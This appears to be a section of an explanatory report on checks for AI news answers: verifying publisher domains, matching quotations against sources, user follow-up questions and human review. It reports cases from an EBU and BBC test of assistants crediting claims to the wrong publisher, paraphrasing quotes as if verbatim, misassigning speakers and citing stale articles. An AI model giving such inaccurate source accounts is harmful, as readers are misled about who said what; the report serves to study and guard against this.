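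**Verifying the domain.** Software could require every claim credited to a publisher to link to that publisher's own site. Meta AI's claim about *Le Point* would have failed this check, because the magazine had no such story. On sites that host many publishers, the software would also need to check which one published the content. In the EBU and BBC's test, Gemini credited a claim to Radio France but linked to a YouTube video from the *Telegraph*. Gemini had also taken the claim from a satirical programme, which a correct link wouldn't have revealed. A screenshot without a working link can't pass the check, so the software has to treat its source as unknown.

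A reader can ask a model who published a story and how it identified the publisher, then ask separately what evidence supports a particular claim. This makes it easier to see when an answer rests only on a familiar name. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look again at the evidence and sources usually produces a better answer, though he was drawing on his own experience and not a controlled test. Neither asking separate questions nor using Liao and Cao's evidence-only instruction can expose a forger who invents named witnesses and official records.

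**Quoting the passage.** A quotation is a safeguard only if a person or program checks it. In the EBU and BBC's test, 12% of the answers with direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. For example, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". A program that searches the source for the exact words would easily catch this. It would not catch ChatGPT crediting a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky. It would also accept an accurate quotation from an old page, such as the 2006 article that Copilot used as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way.

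Leaving the check to users is unlikely to be enough. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. With a scanned page, the program would compare the quotation with a transcript that might be wrong. Showing the user the relevant part of the image beside the quotation would make a misreading easier to spot.

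**Human review.** Companies can't have people check everything. The EBU and BBC needed 271 journalists to evaluate about 3,060 answers. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on interviews with 20 media managers, describes human oversight in newsrooms as increasingly under pressure. Reviewers also need more than the page itself, since people missed many of the generated images in the forgery test described earlier.

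Reviewers can concentrate on payments, names and dates, and on answers that differ between input routes. They should also check a random sample of answers that raised no warning. Otherwise the company would miss mistakes like the six shared ones in the contract example and wouldn't learn how common they are.
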